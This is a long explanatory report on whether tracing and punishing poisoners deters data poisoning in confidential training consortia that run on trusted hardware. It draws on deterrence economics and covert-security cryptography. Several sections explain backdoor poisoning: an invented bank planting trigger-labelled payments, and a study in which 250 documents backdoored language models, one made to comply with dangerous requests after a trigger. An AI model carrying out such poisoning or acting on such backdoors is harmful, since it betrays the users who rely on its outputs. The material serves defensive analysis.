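# Whether credible attribution deters poisoning in confidential data consortia

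## How a confidential data consortium works and who might poison it

A confidential data consortium is a group of organisations that train a shared machine-learning model on pooled data that none of them can see in full. This is most appealing in fields such as health care and finance, where one organisation rarely holds enough examples of a rare disease or a new type of fraud, and the law often forbids it to show its records to anyone else. Special hardware lets organisations pool their records anyway. But because nobody can see a member's data, that member can contribute harmful data without anybody noticing. One answer is to let the other members find out afterwards who did it and punish them. Whether that threat would make members behave better depends on several things, including what the hardware guarantees.

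### From encrypted records to a joint model

The central technology is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) describes a prototype, built mostly at IBM, that shows how a consortium can use a TEE.

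The members first agree on the training algorithm, the model architecture and the settings. Each member then encrypts its records on its own premises, with its own key, and uploads them to a training server that somebody else runs. The server's operator cannot read the records, although in CalTrain it can read each record's label.

Before a member sends its key, it uses remote attestation to check that the server will run the agreed program and not one that copies the data out. The processor computes a hash of the program inside the TEE, a short string that changes if the program changes at all. It then signs a report containing the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer endorses, as *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) explains. The member checks the signature, either through a chain of certificates or through an attestation service, and compares the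 hash with the agreed program's hash. If the hashes match, the member opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE and sends its key through it.

Once it has the keys, the program inside the TEE checks that every batch of data came from a registered member and that nobody altered it on the way. It discards whatever fails, decrypts the rest, shuffles the records together and trains the model. Every member receives the finished model. Because of a licensing problem with Intel's hardware, Gu and colleagues did not run attestation in their prototype and assumed that it had succeeded.

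Speed is the main practical obstacle. The TEEs of 2018 had 128 megabytes of protected memory, so CalTrain kept the data and the first layers of the model inside and ran the remaining layers outside. The problem has eased since then, but *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says that training a large model entirely inside a TEE on an ordinary processor is still often impractical. Its design runs the heavy arithmetic on a fast, unprotected graphics chip, and the TEE spot-checks the results. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the overhead can be substantial even when the graphics chip has its own protection.

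Publicly documented consortia that run this whole procedure on live data are hard to find. The nearest parallel is a pilot project at Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. Swift (2024) convened ten institutions, including HSBC and Deutsche Bank, to test joint fraud detection. *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024) describes the design. Unlike in CalTrain, each bank trains a copy of the model on its own premises and sends back only the resulting changes (this is federated learning), which a server inside a TEE combines. Swift (2025) then announced results from 13 institutions, in which a model trained on ten million artificial transactions was twice as good at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. In the same announcement, Swift said it intended to use real transactions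 in a second phase of tests. The design also keeps the server from learning which bank contributed what, which protects privacy but makes it harder to trace a bad contribution to its source.

### What attestation leaves open

A valid attestation report shows a member that a particular program is running on genuine hardware. The check on each batch shows that the data came from a registered member and arrived intact. Neither check tests whether the data are true, so a bank that encrypts and submits a thousand invented payments would pass both.

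The other members can't inspect the data either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that in confidential training, only the trained model reveals anything about its training data. Anyone who suspects tampering therefore has to look for signs of it in the model's behaviour. Gu and colleagues saw a paradox in how hiding data more thoroughly makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for them. Their remedy was to keep a link between each record and its contributor, though how much such links are worth as evidence is a separate question.

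Attestation shortens the list of suspects. In their survey *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, which has not been peer reviewed, Mohammed, Alhadidi and Ngom (2026) warn that an untrusted server can manipulate how it combines the members' contributions, or collude with a member to corrupt the model. If the server's program runs inside a TEE and every member has checked it, the operator can no longer do this unseen. This assumes that the hardware is secure, and Gu and colleagues set aside side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a chip indirectly. The remaining suspects are the contributors and anyone who may be acting through their accounts.

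### Ten banks and a backdoor

In an example with invented figures, ten banks, A to J, train a fraud-detection model on pooled records inside a TEE. Each bank contributes records of one million past payments, marked as fraudulent or legitimate. Each loses 10 million euros a year to payment fraud, of which the joint model would save 4 million. All ten will use the finished model to decide which payments to block.

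Bank C earns fees from a group of merchants whose payments the other banks often block, with some justification. It adds a few hundred made-up payments to its million records. These payments look fraudulent and share an unusual feature, such as a certain wording in the reference field, but Bank C labels them "legitimate". If the model learns to associate that wording with legitimate payments, all ten banks will let through payments that contain it. Bank C collects the fees, and most of the losses fall on the other nine banks.

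This is poisoning, which means supplying training data meant to make the model behave wrongly. Bank C wants to create a backdoor, which is wrong behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the poisoner. A backdoor is hard to find because the model works properly the rest of the time. Hershkovitz (2026) writes in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that a well-poisoned model's accuracy on clean test data is typically within 1% of an unpoisoned model's. The ten banks could therefore test their model on thousands of ordinary payments and see nothing wrong.

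Poisoning is deliberate by definition. Gu and colleagues also expect some members to submit badly labelled records out of carelessness, which isn't poisoning but may look much the same from the outside. A consortium that punishes poisoning will sometimes be tempted to punish carelessness too.

### How little data it takes

Earlier research on language models assumed that a poisoner needs a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, so a bigger dataset would require proportionally more poison. If that were true, a few hundred bad records would have little effect among nine million honest ones.

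Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. The aim was a model that produces gibberish after the trigger and writes normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by comparing how random the output was with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts.

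One hundred poisoned documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The result has limits. The researchers trained models to produce gibberish, a harmless behaviour chosen partly because it is easy to measure, and Anthropic concedes in its account of the study that earlier work found subtler behaviours harder to plant. Nobody knows whether the pattern holds for models far above 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether these backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product, and in a smaller experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They did test one harmful behaviour during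 fine-tuning, the later stage when developers adapt an existing model. They taught a model to comply with dangerous requests whenever a trigger followed the request. There too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

None of this work involved payment records. Fraud models use tables rather than prose, so the figure of 250 should not be applied to Bank C. The weaker lesson, that dilution protects less than people had assumed, may still apply.

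The reassuring parts of Anthropic's account apply least to a consortium. Anthropic argues that attackers find it harder to get their material into a training set than to produce enough of it, but a consortium member has that access by right. It also argues that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the data after the attacker has chosen the poison. Defenders in a confidential consortium lose that advantage because members have agreed not to look at each other's data.

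### Who might do it

Bank C is a commercial rival of the other nine, but other kinds of actors might also poison the data. Hershkovitz surveys a wide range of them, including criminals who want a fraud-detection model to miss illicit transactions. He also distinguishes insiders with a grievance from insiders recruited by a rival, a criminal group or a foreign service. Five types matter most for a consortium.

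| Culprit | Likely motive | Whose account the poisoned data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial rival | Profit at the other members' expense, or a worse model for competitors | Its own |
| Disgruntled insider | Revenge, or money from an outsider | The employer's |
| Intruder | Getting fraudulent payments through | An honest member's |
| Anonymous joiner | Quick gain, protest or mischief | One with no known person behind it |
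| State-backed organisation | A hidden weakness in another country's systems, for later use | Its own, or that of a front or proxy |

An anonymous joiner could hardly get in among ten licensed banks, but could in a consortium that lets anyone with data enrol.

Attribution means naming the contributor responsible for poisoning and, if possible, the actor behind it. These may be different parties. Suppose the consortium traces the bad records to Bank C's account. If Bank C's management ordered the poisoning, naming the bank also identifies the actor. If an angry employee acted alone, the bank is at fault only for poor supervision. If an intruder stole the bank's credentials, the consortium has identified the correct account but would be punishing a victim if it penalized the bank.

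### What the public record shows

There appears to be no confirmed public case, up to October 2026, of a member poisoning a confidential data consortium.

Data poisoning does happen. Hershkovitz presents four prominent "real-world" cases, though two are research demonstrations, one on Wikipedia and image datasets and one on a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. The other two happened on public platforms. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages within 16 hours of its launch, and a Russian-linked network of fake news sites placed more than 1,900 links in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, where they can end up in training data. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, describes a covert trade in planting false data and backdoors in large AI models.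 None of these cases involved a closed group training on hidden data.

This offers little comfort, because few such consortia seem to exist, so there has been little to poison. A successful backdoor also leaves hardly any trace. Every fraud model misses some fraud, so when Bank H loses money on a payment with an odd reference, it has no particular reason to suspect the model, let alone Bank C. Members who did discover the poisoning might well prefer to settle the matter quietly.

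Older surveys suggest the same. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) found that practitioners had encountered poisoning in practice, including incidents the media never reported, although ordinary security incidents were more common. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) adds that the number of vulnerable organisations is unknown, because nobody knows how many give outsiders access to their training data.

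An empty public record of poisoning is weak evidence that deterrence works, because the record might well be empty even if deterrence failed. Suppose that each act of poisoning had a one-in-twenty chance of ever becoming public (the figure is a guess). Ten separate acts would then leave no public trace about 60% of the time, since 0.95 to the tenth power is roughly 0.6.

### Punishment and denial

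The nine honest banks can discourage Bank C in two ways. Deterrence by denial means making poisoning unlikely to succeed. For example, the program inside the TEE could filter out suspicious records before training or limit how far any one member's data can move the model. Deterrence by punishment means threatening a penalty afterwards, such as expulsion or the loss of a deposit. Punishment, unlike denial, requires knowing who the poisoner is. It therefore needs credible attribution, meaning attribution reliable enough, and provable enough to others, that a would-be poisoner can expect to be punished.

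Denial would be preferable if it worked well, because it prevents the harm, but at present it seems to work poorly against a careful poisoner. Hershkovitz reports that filters catch crude attacks but miss records designed to look normal, and that many detectors do only slightly better than chance when poison makes up less than 1% of the data. He bases the last claim on a study of code-writing models, so it is uncertain how far it applies to payments, but a few hundred records in ten million is far below 1%. Strict filters also discard rare but genuine records, which in fraud detection are the ones the banks joined to get.

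Preventing poisoning therefore depends heavily on the threat of punishment, which will deter Bank C only if the bank expects to lose more by being caught than the merchants' fees are worth.

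## When poisoning pays: gain, chance of punishment and size of the penalty

The standard way to weigh Bank C's fees against its possible punishment comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to be better off than he would be by spending his time and money on something else. He meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery, and it applies as easily to a bank that breaks a consortium's rules.

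Suppose that poisoning brings Bank C a gain of b, over and above what it earns as an honest member. With probability q, the sanction probability, the consortium ends up punishing it, which costs it S. On average, then, poisoning leaves Bank C better off by b − qS. If Bank C cares only about averages (economists call this being risk neutral), the threat deters it when

b ≤ q × S.

S includes everything the punishment costs Bank C, such as any fees it has to hand back. Suppose the merchants' fees are worth 2 million euros to Bank C after expenses. A penalty of 2 million would be just enough if the consortium punished every poisoner, but it would have to be 20 million if the consortium punished one in ten.

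### From an alarm to a penalty

Bank C pays a penalty only if the other banks notice that something is wrong with the model, trace the bad records to Bank C, conclude that it supplied them deliberately, and then carry out the punishment. Suppose the chances of these steps are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, each assuming that the previous step succeeded. Their product, q, is about 0.30, so the penalty must be at least 6.7 million.

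Seven in ten poisoners would escape punishment, even though none of these figures looks especially low. A consortium that considered only its detection probability of 0.6 would set a penalty of 3.3 million, half of what it needs.

Improving some steps would also raise q more than improving others. If the banks always carried out the punishment, q would rise only from 0.30 to 0.34, but it would rise to 0.45 if they noticed 90% of poisoning instead of 60%. Better records of who supplied what would raise the chance of tracing poisoned data to its supplier.

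These figures are averages. The members most capable of poisoning are less likely to be punished, so they are the hardest to deter. If Bank C designs its backdoor so well that the others have only a 0.2 chance of noticing it, q falls to 0.10 and the necessary penalty triples.

### When the consortium punishes an honest member

So far, honest members have had nothing to fear. The economist I. P. L. Png dropped that assumption in 1986, and Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, set out his result as a simple inequality. Let q1 be the chance that the consortium punishes a member that poisons, and q0 the chance that it punishes one that doesn't. Poisoning now brings b − q1S on average, while honesty brings −q0S. The threat works only if

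b ≤ (q1 − q0) × S.

A penalty deters poisoning only to the extent that a guilty bank is more likely to be punished (q1) than an innocent one (q0). A bank that might lose its money even if it is honest has less reason to be honest. If the gain from poisoning (b) is 2 million, q1 is 0.30 and q0 is 0.02, the penalty must be at least 7.1 million, and each honest member bears an expected loss of about 0.14 million. Both figures rise quickly as the consortium gets worse at telling the guilty from the innocent.

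| Chance of punishing a poisoner (q1) | Chance of punishing an honest member (q0) | Penalty needed, € million | Expected loss of each honest member, € million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 6.7 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.02 | 7.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 20 | 4.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 25 | 0.5 |

In the fourth row, the expected loss equals the 4 million that each bank saves a year by using the joint model, so an honest bank would gain nothing by joining.

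Even the second row could drive honest members away. The expected loss of 0.14 million is small compared with 4 million, but a bank punished by mistake pays the full 7.1 million, nearly two years' savings. If mistakes strike the nine honest banks independently, the chance that at least one is wrongly punished in a given training round is about 17%. A cautious bank might refuse to take that risk, and so might one that expects little from the model. Rizzolli and Stanca credit Kaplow and Shavell (1994) with the general point that judicial errors discourage people from taking part in useful activities. Members that hope to make extra money by poisoning have the least reason to leave.

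Demanding less proof can weaken deterrence. Suppose the banks become more willing to infer intent, which raises the third step from 0.8 to 0.95 and q1 to 0.36. If the same change raises q0 from 0.02 to 0.10, because the banks now mistake more carelessness for malice, the difference between q1 and q0 falls from 0.28 to 0.26. The consortium would then punish more members and deter less poisoning. Better evidence, by contrast, can raise q1 and lower q0 together.

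#### An experiment on mistaken punishment

Rizzolli and Stanca tested the theory on students in Milan. Each player started with 10 euros and could take another 10 from a stranger, at the risk of a 10-euro fine. In the first study, with 48 students, 29.2% stole when every thief and no honest player was fined. When half the thieves escaped the fine, 81.3% stole. When every thief and half the honest players were fined, 86.5% stole. In the last two versions, stealing paid 5 euros more than honesty on average.

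Wrongly fining honest players thus weakened deterrence at least as much as letting thieves go. A second study, in which 144 students made one decision each, found a wider gap, of 91.7% against 75.0%. The gap disappeared when the researchers changed the starting amounts so that theft was equally attractive in both versions. They attribute the gap to risk aversion, since losing 10 euros hurts an honest player more than a thief who has just gained 10.

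Error rates of 50% are far above the 2% assumed for the banks, and a student with 10 euros at stake may not behave like a bank. But Nicita and Rizzolli (2014) argue in *In dubio pro reo* that small error rates can matter more than their size suggests, because people tend to overweight small probabilities. In the first version of the Milan game, the average gain from theft was exactly zero, which is the break-even point of Becker's condition, yet more than a quarter of the students stole. A consortium should therefore set its penalty well above the break-even level.

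#### Which mistakes weaken deterrence

The type of mistake also matters. Rizzolli and Stanca describe an objection by Henrik Lando (2006), who separates mistakes about who did something from mistakes about whether anyone did it. Suppose Bank D has a 2% chance of being blamed for Bank C's poison, whether or not Bank D poisons too. Poisoning wouldn't change that risk, so the risk doesn't tempt Bank D to poison. A mistake about the act is more harmful. If the consortium sometimes takes sloppy labelling for poisoning, a bank can be penalized when nobody has poisoned anything, which makes honesty less attractive. Both types of mistake still make membership less attractive, so both can keep honest banks out.

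### Whether poisoners calculate, and with which numbers

Becker's theory assumes only that offenders respond to incentives, not that they know everything or calculate instantly. A bank seems more likely to fit that assumption than a teenage car thief, since it employs people to price risk.

However, it's always a person who invents the payments. A manager at Bank C might get a bonus 50,000 euros larger if the merchants' payments go through. If the scheme is discovered, the bank loses 7.1 million euros, but the manager may lose only a job. Shavell, in *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability*, takes up the problem that a firm can punish its own staff only so much. This complicates the usual view that a firm should pay for the harm it causes because it will then take proper care to prevent harm. The manager weighs a personal gain against a personal penalty, and the consortium has little control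 over either.

No one at Bank C knows q either. They have to guess, and with no public cases to go by, they could be far off. If they believe that q1 is 0.10 when it is 0.30, a penalty of 7.1 million will deter them only from gains of up to about 0.6 million. Tyler (2024) reviews research on perceived risk and concludes that people's estimates of the risk often, though not always, affect how frequently they break rules. The perceived likelihood of punishment matters most, then its speed, then its severity.

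People can also miss large changes in the real risk. Randi Hjalmarsson studied young American men as they reached the age at which they would be tried as adults, when punishment becomes much more likely and more severe. Nagin reports in *Deterrence* that their estimates of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by only 5.2 percentage points on average, and that she found no convincing evidence that they changed their behaviour. Similarly, a consortium that doubled its ability to trace poison might deter little additional poisoning unless members heard about the improvement and believed it.

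### Can a bigger penalty make up for a small chance of punishment?

In the formula, halving q while doubling S, or the reverse, leaves deterrence unchanged. Catching people costs money, whereas raising a fine costs almost nothing, so if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy would be to impose enormous fines on very few of them. Becker drew this conclusion himself but also saw reasons to doubt it.

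One is that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh, so q falls as S rises. The ten banks could easily behave this way, since they would be voting to ruin a business partner. Suppose they raise the penalty from 7.1 million to 20 million, and their willingness to impose it drops from 0.9 to 0.3. Then q1 falls to about 0.10. Even if wrongful punishments become rarer in the same proportion, the larger penalty deters only gains of up to 1.9 million, so Bank C's 2 million of fees are worth the risk again.

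Deterrence also depends on the offender's attitude to risk. Becker showed that a risk-averse offender responds more to a percentage rise in the penalty than to the same percentage rise in the chance of punishment, while an offender who enjoys risk responds more to the chance. People with experience in the courts widely believed that the chance mattered more, and early comparisons of American states seemed to support this, so Becker inferred that offenders tend to like risk. That inference now looks weak because, as Nagin points out, studies of this type couldn't separate the effect of punishment on crime from the effect of crime on punishment.

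#### The evidence from criminology

Better research has since supported a similar practical conclusion. In the same review, which restates the findings of his 2013 survey, Nagin argues that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment.

California's "three strikes" law threatened 25 years or more in prison for a third serious offence. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people who had two qualifying convictions with people whose second trial for a qualifying offence had ended in a lesser conviction. The first group, which faced the 25-year threat, had arrest rates about 20% lower. That is a modest effect for such a severe threat, and the researchers thought the cost of imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. In Richmond, Virginia, Project Exile sent people with criminal records who committed gun crimes to federal court, where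 sentences were much longer. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig compared the city's gun homicides with those of cities that had followed similar trends, and found no apparent deterrent effect. David Lee and Justin McCrary looked for a sudden fall in offending when Floridians turned 18 and became subject to adult punishment. They found a tiny drop that was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Efforts to increase the risk of arrest have worked better. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd randomly assigned some high-crime spots in Minneapolis roughly twice the usual police patrols, and total crime calls there fell by 6% to 13%. Crime also fell significantly during terrorism alerts in Washington, D.C., when police presence reportedly rose by half.

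Severity has some effect. In a randomized trial of ways to collect unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short stay in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin reads the evidence as showing diminishing returns to severity: moving from no punishment to some matters a lot, while adding years to an already long sentence achieves little or nothing.

#### How far this applies to a consortium

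None of these studies concerned organisations, and there are reasons to think that severe penalties deter organisations better than individuals. The twentieth year of a prison sentence is a remote prospect to a young man, whereas every million of a 20 million euro fine is an immediate loss to a bank. Raising the penalty to make up for a low chance of punishment fails with long prison sentences, but it might work tolerably well with fines, at least up to the amount that a member can pay.

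The evidence on certainty of punishment also supports attribution less than it appears to. Nagin distinguishes police who make arrests after a crime from police whose visible presence prevents it, and he thinks most deterrence comes from visible presence. He also doubts that better investigations raise the risk of arrest much. Tracing poison months after training is detective work, and no one watches Bank C while it prepares its records. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply while fraud was less affected. This suggests that visible policing had less influence on fraud, and poisoning a payments model is more like fraud than robbery.

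Nagin adds that almost all the evidence concerns the first step, apprehension. In the arithmetic above, a 10% improvement in any step is equally valuable, but people may not respond that way. For a bank, being identified to the other nine could be worse than the fine, in which case tracing matters more to it than the later steps.

A fine deters less the later it is imposed. If the backdoor is discovered three years after Bank C has collected its fees, and Bank C discounts future money at 10% a year, the fine must rise from 7.1 million to 9.5 million to have the same effect.

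### Why a rival gains from spoiling the model

Bank C's gain came from merchants, but a competitor might poison simply because it does better when the others do worse. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, built a mathematical model of this situation. In its simplest version, each member wants to estimate an average, such as the typical loss on a fraudulent payment. Each sends its own figure to a server, which averages the figures and returns the result. A member's payoff is

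(average squared error of the others) − λ × (its own squared error),

where λ is the importance it attaches to its own accuracy.

A member can distort its figure by adding random noise. Only that member knows what it added, so only it can subtract the noise's effect from the shared figure and lose nothing. With ten members, noise with a variance of 100 adds 1 to the expected squared error of everyone else who relies fully on the shared figure. More noise is always better for the sender, as long as the others give the shared figure any weight. Dorner and colleagues prove that the game therefore has no equilibrium in which everyone's distortion stays finite. At least some members distort without limit, and collaboration becomes worthless.

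Outright collapse is possible only if members can send absurd figures. In an appendix, Dorner and colleagues cap the noise at a level comparable to the natural variation between members. Everyone then adds as much noise as the cap allows, but the shared estimate is still roughly as good as under honest cooperation. The cap is a form of deterrence by denial, and it works rather well against this crude kind of sabotage.

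#### A charge for being different

Their main remedy is a payment. Each member pays an amount C multiplied by the squared distance between its figure and the average of all the figures, and the other members share the money. With N members, honesty becomes an equilibrium if

C > 1 / ((N − 1)² − 1).

For ten members, noise stops being profitable once C is above 1/80, because the noise that earned its sender 1 now costs it 80C on average, net of what it receives from the others. When everyone is honest, the payments average out to zero. An honest member also does better in the group than alone if λ is above about 0.12 and the others take part honestly.

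This assumes that members value accuracy and money on a common scale. For cases where they don't, Dorner and colleagues propose sending a less accurate result to any member whose figure looks suspicious. They later corrected this part, after an attempt to verify the mathematics formally with a language model revealed a missing assumption. The penalty works only on members that care how accurate the shared result is, since a member that ignores the result is unaffected when it gets worse and can add as much noise as it likes.

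They also extended the payment scheme to training over many rounds. The proof covers only random noise that members choose in advance, and only a mathematically convenient type of model that excludes neural networks, so they tested neural networks in simulations. They trained one network to recognize characters handwritten by 3,597 people, treating each writer as a member, and another to judge the sentiment of tweets. A third of the members added varying amounts of noise, and the researchers calculated what each amount would have earned under different penalties. With a large enough penalty, members in both simulations did best by adding almost no noise. When the server took the median of the updates instead of their average, members could do just as much damage by adding more noise, but the penalty still removed the incentive.

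Honest members incurred only small penalties on the handwriting data. With the penalty set at four times the level needed to deter strong noise, 90% of them lost less than 0.006 in total, while the noise worsened the model's error score by 0.042. Honest members fared worse on the tweets. At the highest penalty tested, one in ten lost 0.034 or more, compared with damage of 0.079 from noise. These were calculations on public datasets, and no real competitors decided whether to cheat.

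The scheme makes a small charge every time, the reverse of Becker's cheap policy of rare, enormous penalties. Nobody has to raise an alarm, trace anything or decide whether Bank C meant harm, because the charge depends only on how far the bank's contribution lies from the average. A program inside a TEE could in principle calculate the charge without showing anyone the data.

The drawback is that the charge penalises unusual data as heavily as dishonest data. The proof assumes that all members draw their data from the same underlying population and can't predict whether theirs will stand out, but real banks often can. If Bank J mainly serves farmers, whose payments bunch around the harvest, its data will lie far from the average every time, and it will pay as much as a bank that deliberately shifted its figures by the same amount. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that such members might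 stay away, even though their data may be the most useful for the model. They recommend keeping the charge as low as possible and applying it only to firms. They also warn that a large enough group of colluding members could pull the average towards its own data and pay less.

A charge for deviation would hardly matter to Bank C, because a few hundred invented payments make up less than 0.1% of its million records and would barely move any average. In Dorner's setting, the damage from one member's noise shrinks with the square of the number of members, but the number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor stayed nearly constant as the clean data grew. The charge could restrain a rival that wants to make the whole model worse. Against a backdoor, the other banks still have to trace the records to Bank C and prove that it planted them.

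## What makes an accusation credible

Suppose the other nine banks accuse Bank C of planting the backdoor. Bank C has reason to fear the accusation only if four things hold. Somebody has to notice that the model misbehaves. The accusation has to name the right bank. People who took no part in the investigation, such as a judge or a regulator, have to be able to check the evidence. And nobody should be able to produce equally good evidence against an innocent bank.

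A consortium can have some of these without the others. An informant at Bank C might convince the other banks but leave them with nothing to show a court. A signed upload log would convince anyone, but it would prove only who sent a file. Noticing the harm and naming the right bank make a poisoner more likely to be punished, and protection against framing makes an honest member less likely to be. Checkable evidence can also increase the penalty, because customers, courts and regulators can act on it too.

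Cryptographers have an exact theory of credible accusations. It works well against members that break the rules of a joint computation, but a member can poison the data without breaking any of them.

### Cheats who fear getting caught

The theory comes from secure multiparty computation, a family of techniques that let several parties compute a result from their private data without showing each other the data. It uses mathematics to do roughly what a TEE does with hardware. Designers of these protocols used to assume either that every party follows the instructions but snoops on whatever it receives, or that a dishonest party will do anything. Protocols built on the first assumption are fast but offer weak protection, while those built on the second were for a long time too slow for most practical uses.

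In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) proposed an intermediate model, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but reluctant to be caught. They thought this described many companies and political actors, for which the embarrassment would be too damaging.

The definition of cheating starts from an ideal world in which every party hands its data to a perfectly trustworthy outsider, who does the computation and returns the results. A party cheats if it achieves something in the real protocol that it couldn't have achieved in the ideal world, such as reading another party's data. The protocol has a deterrence factor of ε if, whenever a party's strategy lets it cheat successfully with probability p, the honest parties catch it with probability at least ε × p. The bound includes p because a party that behaves honestly in 99 runs out of 100 can be caught in only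 one of them.

Aumann and Lindell add two conditions that matter for punishment: the protocol must have only a negligible chance of accusing an honest party, and all the honest parties must name the same culprit, since a group that disagrees about who cheated can't punish anyone. In the strictest version of their definition, a cheat who is caught learns nothing. In the looser version, a caught cheat may still learn something, which they compare to letting a captured bank robber keep the money.

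Their protocol for two parties shows where ε comes from. One party prepares a garbled circuit, an encrypted form of the computation that the other party can run without seeing the data inside. A dishonest preparer could garble a different computation from the agreed one, so the preparer has to send ℓ copies. The other party opens all but one, chosen at random, and runs the remaining copy. A single bad copy goes undetected only if it is the unopened one, which has probability 1/ℓ.

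The preparer also supplies the keys with which the other party enters its own data. It could include a faulty key for one possible value of a data bit and learn the bit by seeing whether the computation fails. The protocol prevents this by splitting each bit into m random pieces. The preparer learns nothing about the bit unless it tampers with all m, and then it escapes with a probability of at most 2^(1−m). Together, the two checks give

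ε = (1 − 1/ℓ) × (1 − 2^(1−m)).

With three copies and three pieces, ε is 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/2. With ten of each, ε is about 0.9, but the parties must send more than three times as many circuits. If punishment always followed detection, ε would equal the sanction probability in the deterrence inequality.

### A proof that outsiders can check

In Aumann and Lindell's model, the honest party knows who cheated but can't prove it to anyone else. Asharov and Orlandi (2012), in *Calling out Cheaters*, point out that an accuser could invent the whole exchange of messages, and an outsider couldn't tell it from a real one. They worry particularly about a powerful company that cheats a private citizen, whom nobody would believe without proof.

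Asharov and Orlandi's remedy is a certificate of cheating. Each party first registers a public key, which lets anyone check its digital signature. When an honest party catches a cheat, it runs an algorithm called Blame, which turns its record of the exchange into a certificate. Anyone can then check the certificate with a second algorithm, Judgement, which returns either the cheat's identity or "none". Asharov and Orlandi require that a genuine certificate always convicts the cheat and that nobody can make one that convicts an honest party. The certificate must also reveal nothing about the accuser's private data, because otherwise victims might prefer to keep quiet.

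Signing every message wouldn't achieve this, because a cheat who sees that the next check will expose it can stop replying, which leaves the accuser with a suspicion and no proof. Asharov and Orlandi therefore make each party hand over signed answers to every possible check before it knows which one the other party will open. They use a signed form of oblivious transfer, a technique that lets a receiver take one of two messages without the sender learning which. By the time the cheat could learn that it has failed, the other party already holds the signed evidence. *Covert Security with Public Verifiability* (Hong, Katz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a certificate that takes up only 354 bytes.

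Asharov and Orlandi also work out how large ε must be. Let U_h be a party's payoff from honesty, U_c its payoff from cheating undetected, and U_f its payoff when it gets caught. Honesty pays better if

ε > (U_c − U_h) / (U_c − U_f).

This is the deterrence inequality in different symbols, with the gain from cheating in the numerator and the full cost of punishment in the denominator. Publicity lowers U_f. Suppose a cheat stands to gain 2 million euros over honesty. If getting caught by one partner leaves it 2 million worse off than honesty would have, ε must exceed 1/2. If public exposure leaves it 18 million worse off, ε only has to exceed 0.1, and the protocol can run with fewer copies. The argument assumes that severe punishment can make up for a low chance of punishment, so the doubts about that assumption apply here too.

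### Why harmful data break no rule

In the ideal world, Bank C would hand its million records, including the few hundred invented ones, to the trustworthy outsider. The outsider would train the model as agreed and return it, backdoor included, to all ten banks. Under Aumann and Lindell's definition, a dishonest party may explicitly submit "some other input of the same length" in place of its real data. Bank C could have planted the backdoor in the ideal world, so it hasn't cheated in their sense. Even a protocol with ε = 1, which catches every cheat, could let the backdoor through every time without ever producing a certificate that names Bank C.

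It is well known that secure computation doesn't check whether the inputs are true. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (Agrawal, Gascón and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the standard example of two millionaires who find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. Either of them could lie about it. A consortium that uses a TEE has the same gap, since attestation doesn't test the data either.

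The banks could add rules about the data, so that submitting some kinds of harmful data would break them. Agrawal and colleagues mention protocols that test whether the inputs satisfy a stated condition and continue only if they do. For example, the training program could reject any payment that the receiving bank hasn't also signed. Bank C could then no longer invent payments without an accomplice, but it could still arrange real ones with the merchants and label them "legitimate". A signature can show who judged a payment to be legitimate, but not whether that judgement is right.

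### Sealing the data in advance

A consortium can bind each member to its data before training starts by requiring a cryptographic commitment. The member combines its data with a random number, hashes the two together, and hands over the hash. Nobody can work out the data from the hash, and the member can't later find different data that produce the same hash.

Agrawal and colleagues designed an efficient commitment check for covert adversaries. The party committing to its data submits a short hash for each value of an index, and the other party picks one value at random. The secure computation then recomputes only that hash and compares it with the one submitted. A party that has switched its data gets caught with a probability of nearly one half, and repeating the check brings this close to certainty. In their experiments, the check ran up to 60 times faster than one based on a standard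 hash function and needed up to 36 times less communication.

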